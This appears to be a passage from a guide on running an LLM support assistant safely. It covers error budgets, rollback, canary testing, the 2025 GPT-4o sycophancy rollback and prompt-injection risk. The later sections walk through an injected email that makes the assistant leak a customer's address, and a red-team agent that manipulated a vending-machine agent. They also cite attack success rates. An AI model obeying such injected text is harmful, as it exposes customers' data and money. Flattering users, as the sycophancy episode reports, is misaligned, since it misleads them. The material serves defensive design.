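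The team also needs to leave room in the budget for incidents. In a hypothetical case from Google Cloud, background errors normally use half of a service's budget. If the same were true of the assistant, an out-of-date returns policy that caused 500 extra wrong answers a day would use up the other half, 1,400 wrong answers, in less than three days. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that freezing releases for a month after one very bad day may be impractical, but recommends at least slowing them drastically to free up time for repairs. A freeze leaves the faulty version running, so the team still has to repair or withdraw it.

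Severe failures need a separate budget. If every wrong answer counts equally, revealing a customer's home address uses 1/2,800 of the allowance, the same as a wrong delivery estimate. Giving the disclosure more weight doesn't solve the problem, because a team with few ordinary errors could still treat a disclosure or two as affordable. The company might set these limits instead:

| Failure | Allowance in four weeks | Response |
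|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that the customer can put right | 2,800 | Stop new releases once the allowance is used up |
| Wrong promise that costs more than $200 | 5 | Send questions on that topic to staff |
| Disclosure of personal data, or dangerous product advice | 0 | Switch off the function after one case and investigate |

A team that sets its allowance for bad outputs at zero commits to acting after one failure. Failures may still happen, and no realistic number of clean tests could rule them out.

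### People whom the average leaves out

The person harmed may never have used the assistant. For example, a man who shares a shopping account with his former partner might ask where her latest parcel is going, and the assistant might tell him her new address. He would rate the conversation highly because he got what he wanted, and she might never learn how he found her.

The flattering models that Cheng and colleagues studied cause a milder version of this problem, because the other person in the conflict may not get an apology. The Decoder describes an example from the study in which a user asked whether it was acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up, which may please the user but leaves somebody else to remove the rubbish.

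A chatbot can harm people who don't use it. A customer who dislikes it can phone instead, but these people can't opt out, and they can't notice or correct a bad output. The team therefore can't judge their tolerance from that of users. The company should count harm to them against the severe budget, however well the assistant serves its customers, and let people report such harm without an account.

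Averages can also hide severe harm to a few users. An average cost of $25 might mean that every wrong answer costs $25, or that 95 out of 100 cost $10 and the other five cost $310 each, because those customers are short of money or can't easily find help. In the second case, 5% of the errors cause 62% of the harm.

Some users are more likely than others to accept wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so. Cheng and colleagues note earlier evidence that flattering AI poses risks to people already vulnerable to manipulation or delusion.

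The support team should therefore set limits for particular groups as well as for all customers. Staff will need to read extra conversations from small groups, because an ordinary sample contains too few. A group that makes up 5% of conversations accounts for only 280 of the 5,600 that staff read, and those would contain one or two errors at the budgeted rate. The team often won't know which customers are vulnerable, and asking may be intrusive, but it can pick out conversations about topics such as missed payments, medical products or a death in the family.

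### The cost of refusing all error

Withdrawing the assistant until it makes no mistakes would also harm customers, who would lose quick answers that are usually right. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, because the cost rises steeply as a service approaches it, while each improvement helps users less.

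Shaw and Nave's results support this argument, even though their participants were poor at noticing errors. If ChatGPT is right with probability *q*, and people respond as they did in the first experiment, the share of puzzles they solve is

71.0% × *q* + 31.5% × (1 − *q*)

People would solve more with the assistant than the 45.8% they solved alone whenever *q*, the share of the time it is right, is above about 36%. If it is right 95% of the time, they would solve 69%. But the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, and people might change how they use the assistant as its accuracy changes.

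If each correct answer from the support assistant saves $4 of staff time, the assistant saves about $75,000 a day, 30 times the $2,500 of daily harm that the budget allows. But the company gets those savings while customers bear much of the harm, so the comparison justifies the budget only if customers also benefit, through faster answers or compensation for mistakes.

The argument also assumes that people do better with the service than without it. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants who used AI medical assistants were no better at identifying conditions than those who didn't, so withdrawing the assistants would not have made people worse at it. The support team can test the assumption for its own service by giving the same sample of past questions to the assistant and to its staff, then comparing how many answers were wrong, how serious the errors were and how long customers would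 have waited.

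## Measure how fast a bad release is noticed and withdrawn

An error budget helps only if the team notices in time that failures are using it up too fast. A new version can raise the assistant's failure rate overnight, and the harm then depends on how long that version keeps answering customers. The team can shorten that time with a rollback, which returns the product to an earlier version.

### The exposure calculation

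Exposure is the number of extra failures that customers meet before the team restores the old version:

exposure = conversations per day × extra failure rate × (days to notice + days to decide + days to restore)

Time to notice starts when the first customer encounters the fault and ends when the team knows that the release caused it. Time to decide then runs until someone orders the withdrawal, and time to restore runs from that order until the last customer is back on the old version.

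Suppose a new version raises the share of conversations with a wrong answer from 2% to 5%. (Both rates are above the error budget set earlier, to keep the arithmetic simple.) At 20,000 conversations a day, customers get 600 extra wrong answers daily. If the team takes four days to notice, half a day to decide and half a day to restore the old version, customers get 3,000 extra wrong answers, 2,400 of them before the team notices. An instant rollback would prevent 300 of these, and noticing in two days instead of four would prevent 1,200. If only 5% of customers had received the new version, there would have been 150 extra wrong answers over the same five days.

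AI faults often take a long time to notice because the service keeps running normally while its answers get worse. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI incidents also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65 (Microsoft withheld the real units). The data is old, and almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Most of the serious incidents also involved slow or failed services, and only 14.5% involved invalid output.

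Customer complaints are also an unreliable sign of a bad release, because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Customers with delivery questions may not become pickier at the same rate, but if they did, the complaint rate for an unchanged assistant would rise by about 10 percentage points in six months and only 0.3 in five days. The team should therefore compare a new version with the old one over the same few days, rather than with last spring's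 complaint figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the sequence:

- Before the release, tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response.
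- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday 25 April.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI was sure there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.
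- On Tuesday 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

About three of the five days passed before OpenAI was sure there was a problem. A smaller release would have exposed fewer people, but it would not by itself have revealed the problem. The A/B test was already a small release, and it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product, all of which go up when people enjoy flattery. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

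OpenAI says testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but its employees gave reporters a different account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people had doubts before the release and managers gave more weight to the metrics.

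The rollback did not restore a good version either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to an update from late March, although Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A team therefore needs to know which earlier version it would trust, because the most recent one may share the fault.

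OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### The Claude Code postmortem of April 2026

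Three separate changes to the software around the model made Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, describes each change.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live | Why testing didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and Anthropic accepted this in exchange for speed |
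| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Weeks of internal testing and a narrower set of evals showed no loss |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a different build from the one customers had.

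The length instruction limited text to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it was from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, a team testing each version on a separate sample of tasks would need about 2,900 runs per version to have a good chance of detecting it.

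When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, most of the 34 days before it reversed the change went on deciding what to do, whereas noticing the problem usually takes longest. Users complained soon after 4 March. Anthropic responded with notices and a clearer way to choose the effort level, but most users stayed with the new default, and Anthropic didn't reverse the change until April. A better eval would not have helped much, because Anthropic already had a result showing a small loss and misjudged how much its customers would mind.

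Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 open when he wrote it. For the support assistant, the equivalent might be customers who return to a chat the next day. The team should check its traffic records before it treats a pattern of use as rare.

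InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. The postmortem doesn't verify all her claims, but her method suggests a way to detect a bad release without knowing the correct answers. For example, a support team could track how often the assistant looks up the returns policy before answering a question about returns.

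Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public build and to run a broad set of evals on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

### Shadow tests

A shadow test runs the new version on real conversations without letting customers see its answers. The support team would do it in four steps:

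1. Copy each customer message to the new version, together with the conversation so far.
2. Connect the new version to a copy of the company's systems, because otherwise it could pay a second refund.
3. Store its answers and send the customer only the old version's.
4. Grade both sets of answers and look into the differences.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to embodied agents (AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's). Of the faults it detected, 60% appeared in an isolated test environment and the other 40% appeared only in shadow mode. For example, unstable repeated attempts at a task appeared only under live timing. The split will differ for a support chatbot, but its real inputs and timing also vary in ways that a test environment doesn't reproduce.

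In a shadow test, customers see only the old version's answers and reply to those. We can therefore use the test to evaluate the new version one turn at a time, but not to see how a whole conversation with it would have gone.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of customers and compares it with the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to send the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a release process that uses the judgement. For the assistant, this means:

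1. Assign a random 5% of customers to the new version, and keep each customer on the same version throughout.
2. Choose a control group of the same size from the customers who still have the old version.
3. Grade conversations from both groups over the same days, without telling the graders which version produced them.
4. After a number of conversations fixed in advance, widen the release or withdraw it under a rule that is also fixed in advance.

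The number of graded conversations needed in each group depends on the old failure rate *p*₁ and the new one *p*₂. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, it is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 5%, this gives 585 conversations per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 590. The 5% canary handles 1,000 conversations a day, so the team has enough in 14 hours if it grades them all. If staff grade 300 a day, half from each group, they need four days. With an 80% chance of detection, one in five releases this bad will pass.

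| Wrong answers rise from 2% to | Conversations per group | Time at a 5% canary, all graded | Extra wrong answers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 3 hours | 11 |
| 5% | 590 | 14 hours | 18 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 4 days | 38 |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 14 days | 69 |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends trying prompt changes on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the assistant, that means 1,000 to 4,000 conversations, which is enough to detect a rise to 5%. Only a 48-hour canary on 10% of traffic could detect a rise to 3%, and no canary in the recommended range could detect a rise to 2.5%.

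A poor grader makes the canary take longer to detect a bad release. If an LLM grader catches 70% of wrong answers and raises no false alarms, detecting the rise to 5% takes about 850 conversations per group. If it also marks 5% of good answers as wrong, detection takes about 2,800 per group, or nearly three days' worth.

Mistakes on rare requests take even longer to notice. A 5% canary receives about five deletion requests a day, so a version that wrongly deleted an account in 1% of them would make one such mistake about every 20 days on average. The team therefore can't use a canary to justify removing the person who approves deletions.

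Small canary releases have missed real faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that harmed Claude's answers in August and September 2025, although Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to canary groups first. From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. If a bug like that spoiled half the answers it affected, it would raise a 2% failure rate to 2.4%, and a team would need about 21,000 conversations per group to detect the increase. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected, which peaked at 16%. Teams should therefore treat changes to servers and traffic routing as releases too.

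Pan's *Why Gradual Rollouts Don't Work for AI Features* argues that canaries give AI teams a false sense of control, because error rates and response times stay normal while a model gives bad advice. This is a good reason not to rely on those two measurements. But a canary with graded answers can find a large rise in errors within a day, as the table shows, and Pan also recommends measuring quality for hours or days. Pan's objection about rare inputs is harder to answer, because a small canary may not receive any.

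Customers' questions also change over time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when inputs are drifting, they also drift during the comparison period. Running a control group in the same week removes much of the problem, since both versions get the same mix of questions. But it doesn't show how a version that passed in a quiet November week will handle returns in January.

According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. This is one company's estimate, and wrong answers from an LLM are harder to detect than a crashed app.

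### Automatic rollback

With automatic rollback, the team chooses a limit for a measurement and an observation period before the release. If the measurement crosses the limit during that period, software sends all traffic back to the old version. An overspent error budget can also trigger a rollback. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends rolling back before anyone knows whether the new version caused the problem, because engineers can investigate after customers are safe. Rolling back first removes most of the time spent deciding. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* describes the alternative, in which part of a network stays unreachable while a team debates whether to roll back everything or repair the one broken part.

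AWS's usual alarms watch for faults, slow responses and overloaded machines, so they would miss an answer that gives the wrong return deadline. The support team would need its own alarms for measures such as the share of conversations that fail grading, the amount refunded per hour and the number of customers who ask the same question twice. Documentation for SageMaker, AWS's service for running models, warns that automatic rollback does not work unless someone has set up an alarm.

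Alarms that are too sensitive cause good releases to be withdrawn and lead people to ignore the alarms. In the Microsoft data, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. For the assistant, an unnecessary rollback does little harm if the old version still works, so the team can use a fairly sensitive alarm during a canary.

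### Rehearse the rollback

A team doesn't know how long a rollback takes until it has done one. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* explains that software can work well before and after an update and still fail when the update is rolled back. If the new version of the assistant records refunds with a reason code that the old version can't read, the rollback could stop all refunds. AWS recommends testing explicitly for such problems, because manual analysis is prone to error.

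In a rollback drill, the team releases a harmless new version, lets it handle some conversations, and then withdraws it while someone keeps time. The drill should establish that:

- everything the assistant depends on went back together. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats code, data pipelines and models as one unit for rollback. An old model that searches a new set of policy documents is a combination nobody has tested.
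- the old version can read the records that the new one wrote and continue the conversations it started.
- customers are really using the old version. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the instruction about length, one Reddit user claimed that it was still in the prompt, according to InfoQ. Nobody seems to have settled the point, but a team can check its own system by reading the prompt from a live conversation.
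- the person on duty at the weekend has permission to start the rollback and has done it before.

Rollback helps only when a change caused the fault and the team can reverse it. Microsoft's engineers used rollback for 15.2% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed. Many of the others came from broken hardware, customers' mistakes or sudden demand.

### When another company runs the model

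The company behind the support assistant probably rents its model, so it can reverse its own changes but not its provider's. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name or the address that customers' software calls, and that they rarely publish detailed version numbers. In their small trial of 25 prompts on Claude models, Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed every test, but the next day its code for the same task failed one. This may have been a silent update, but the same prompt can also produce different results by chance, and a few runs aren't enough to tell which happened.

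A provider's priorities may also differ from those of a company using its model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own report shows that the update made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. By publishing these results, OpenAI did more to disclose a limitation than it had in April 2025. But a business that cared mostly about accuracy might have kept the 7 October version if it had the choice.

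Some providers sell dated versions, which they promise not to change. The company should use one where it can, but this doesn't protect it from faults in the provider's servers, such as the routing error at Anthropic in 2025. The company can't control the time to restore after such a fault. Anthropic deployed its fix on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach customers using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September. Few requests on Bedrock had gone to the wrong server, at most 0.18% of those for Sonnet 4.

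The provider may also have retired the old version by the time the company wants it back. The earlier version of the assistant then no longer exists, and what looks like a rollback is really a release of a new combination of old instructions and a newer model. The company can prepare for this in several ways:

- Run a fixed set of tests every day, even when the company has changed nothing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version, prompts or documents change, but the company can't do so after a change it doesn't know about.
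- Set a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, database and login code stayed stable between models while structured output varied more. An average score could hide a fault in the structured commands that the assistant sends to the refund system.
- Record the retirement date of every model version the assistant uses, and test its replacement while the old version is still available for comparison.
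- Keep a second provider's model ready, with its own test results, and include the switch in the rollback drill.
- Build a reduced version of the assistant that only quotes approved policy pages and passes everything else to staff. Customers will wait longer, but the company can run it without any outside model.

### What a withdrawal does not repair

Rollback stops new errors but doesn't reverse old ones, such as wrong refunds and deletions. Other effects are easier to overlook:

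- **Messages already sent.** In five days at full traffic, the faulty version would give about 5,000 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations, and the team would have to find the customers who received them before it could send corrections. A 5% canary would leave about 250 wrong answers in 5,000 conversations.
- **Data disclosed.** An address that another customer has read is beyond recall, like published model weights.
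- **Decisions that users have acted on.** A customer may have missed a return deadline or bought a ticket. Infobae recalls a Reddit user's account of ChatGPT supporting their decision to stop taking a medicine during the sycophancy episode. OpenAI could change the model within days, but it could not restart anyone's treatment.
- **Records the faulty version wrote.** If it noted on a customer's file that the company had promised a 90-day return, the old version will read the note and may repeat the promise.

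The assistant should therefore log which version produced each message, tool call and note. The team can then list everyone who dealt with the faulty version, correct the records it changed, and contact the customers it misled before more of them act on the wrong information.

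## Check whether someone is trying to cause the failure

A quick rollback limits the harm from an accidental fault. It helps much less against someone who is trying to make the assistant fail, because the earlier version has weaknesses too.

Suppose one refund request in 10,000 happens to use wording that makes the assistant pay money the company doesn't owe. At 1,000 requests a day, the company loses $50 about every ten days. There is an 86% chance that a test of 1,500 requests won't include this wording, in which case the assistant passes. But a fraudster who finds the wording can use it in every request.

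Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the assistant fails on input *x*, and *P*(*x*) the share of ordinary requests that use that input. A test on ordinary requests estimates the average failure rate:

Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

An attacker looks for the input with the highest *f*(*x*), which can be close to 100% even when the average is tiny. The rule of three bounds only the average, so it gives no protection against an adaptive adversary, a person or program that changes its inputs in response to the system's defences.

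### A low failure rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and over a 99% chance in 1,000. A program can make 1,000 attempts in a few hours.

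Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when some targets are much weaker than others. If one task in 100 fails half the time and the other 99 never fail, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance that any of 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is only about 1%. Published results show the same effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100. A company can't rely on these lower rates if attackers can choose the weakest task.

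The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from each refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% for conversations. The conversations averaged just under five attacking prompts, and five independent attempts at 2.7% each would have about a 13% chance of at least one success. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. A few models did better in the conversations. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9% of single prompts succeeded but only 30.9% of the longer attacks did. A single-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist a persistent attacker.

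Failures are no longer independent once an attack has worked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public contest against the same models. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, so an attacker who needed 200 attempts to find a weakness may need only two to use it again.

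### How an inbox becomes an attack route

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (a direct injection) or plant them in an email, document or web page that the system will read while working for someone else (an indirect injection).

Suppose the company lets the support assistant answer emails as well as chats, and search the inbox for similar cases. An attack could then run as follows:

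1. The attacker emails a question about a delivery, with instructions for the assistant hidden in the message.
2. The next day, a customer called Maria asks about a late parcel. The assistant searches the inbox for similar cases and reads the attacker's email.
3. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and sends Maria's address to the attacker.
4. It answers Maria's question correctly, so she has no reason to complain.

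Limiting the assistant to the logged-in customer's records doesn't prevent this, because it needs Maria's records to help her. A test set of ordinary emails wouldn't reveal it.

The fourth step is realistic. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, contestants won only if they made the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

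The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an attack on a real business. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models and used it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, sell GPT-Red a $100 item for the same price and cancel another customer's order. The machine's design did include a minimum price, but the owner had set it at $0.50, too low to prevent the loss.

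### The latest published results

Many of the newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own benchmarks and public contests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's December 2026 results for indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) republishes July results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

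| Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest, 24 models, November 2026 | 1 | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) to 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | Gray Swan |
| Indirect injection benchmark, December 2026 | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Indirect injection benchmark, July 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 5 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
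| Same | 15 | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Public contest, 13 models, published March 2026 | 1 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Dziemian and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) as well as prompt injections, and the December benchmark may be a newer version than the one used in July.

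Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. These figures are second-hand, but a 2.87% failure rate would be far too high for an assistant that reads thousands of emails.

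The March contest shows that a low average success rate for attacks can guarantee little. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, at 0.5%, but contestants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. When the organisers reran a selection of the successful attacks, the success rate approached 100% within ten queries for most models. The best models have clearly improved since then.

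Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts when it worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents on 147 adversarial scenarios, and every model failed most of them. Cohen and Simon Segal's company has a commercial interest in AI safety testing, but the gap between its results and Gray Swan's is still a reason not to rely on a success rate from someone else's test.

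### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because LLMs don't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which people type database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by telling the database which text is data, so that it never treats the text as a command. An LLM instead receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The Record quotes the NCSC's conclusion that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance" and that organisations have to manage it through the design and operation of their systems.

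Developers broadly agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, claims that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still thought a fix was possible.

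Evidence that AI agents can resist attacks has improved. The Decoder reported a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent in which attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios had been chosen at random, 129 clean results would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.3%, and attackers don't choose at random. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences, and Dziemian and colleagues note that some of those defences had been reported to stop every attack. A team therefore can't safely assume that the latest defence will do better.

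### What adversarial testing can establish

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, so red teaming gives a lower bound on how vulnerable it is. It also measures how many attempts, how much money or how much skill an attacker needs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that when the nonprofit FAR.AI looked for ways around models' safeguards against dangerous requests, it spent about $58 to break Grok 4.5 and over $14,200 without breaking GPT-5.6 Sol. Other methods or a longer search might still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol.

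Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Most real attackers know less. But a more skilled attacker might have succeeded more often with the same information, and contestants couldn't adapt their attacks over several turns. The rates also average attempts by beginners and experts, although a few skilled people account for a large share of the successes.

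The number of attacks a red team finds is a poor measure of how much it has covered. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. When researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried new attacks, the version trained on the larger collection was easier to break. At worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The likely reason is that the first tool mostly found new wordings of a few attacks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave weaker protection in three of four comparisons.

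The researchers' training method reduced the success of standard attacks to less than 0.5%. Attackers who rewrote their attempts about 250 times still broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A product team that tested only with standard attacks would have missed this.

Testing with attacks that broke weaker models can mislead a team in the same way. None of the contest attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but those that broke Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Results also depend on the type of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's direct injection benchmark, but on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark the two models failed at almost the same rate, 20.0% and 20.8% within 15 attempts. An assistant that reads email needs to be tested against indirect injection.

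A red-team report should therefore include the attackers' success rate after a stated number of adaptive attempts, what they knew, and which safeguards were on. It should also include how often the assistant finished the customer's task. In the retraining experiment, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one kind of attack than the new training method did, but it discarded so much material that the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks.

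### The Rule of Two

Because no test can show that a determined attacker will fail, the team should limit what a successful attack can do. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Stealing Maria's address takes all three, because the assistant has to read the attacker's email, look up her record and send a message. Removing any one of them stops the theft. If an agent needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta presents the rule as a precaution to use until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

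| Version of the support assistant | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Outside action | Needs approval under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all email, searches customer records and sends replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads email and replies using only public policy pages | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reads email and customer records, and writes summaries for staff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
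| Pays refunds from a form with an order number and a fixed list of reasons | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last version works because a fraudster can't put instructions into an order number or a menu choice if software checks both. The company could still use an LLM to read emails and fill in the form, as long as a separate session without access to the emails pays the refund. Dziemian and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next.

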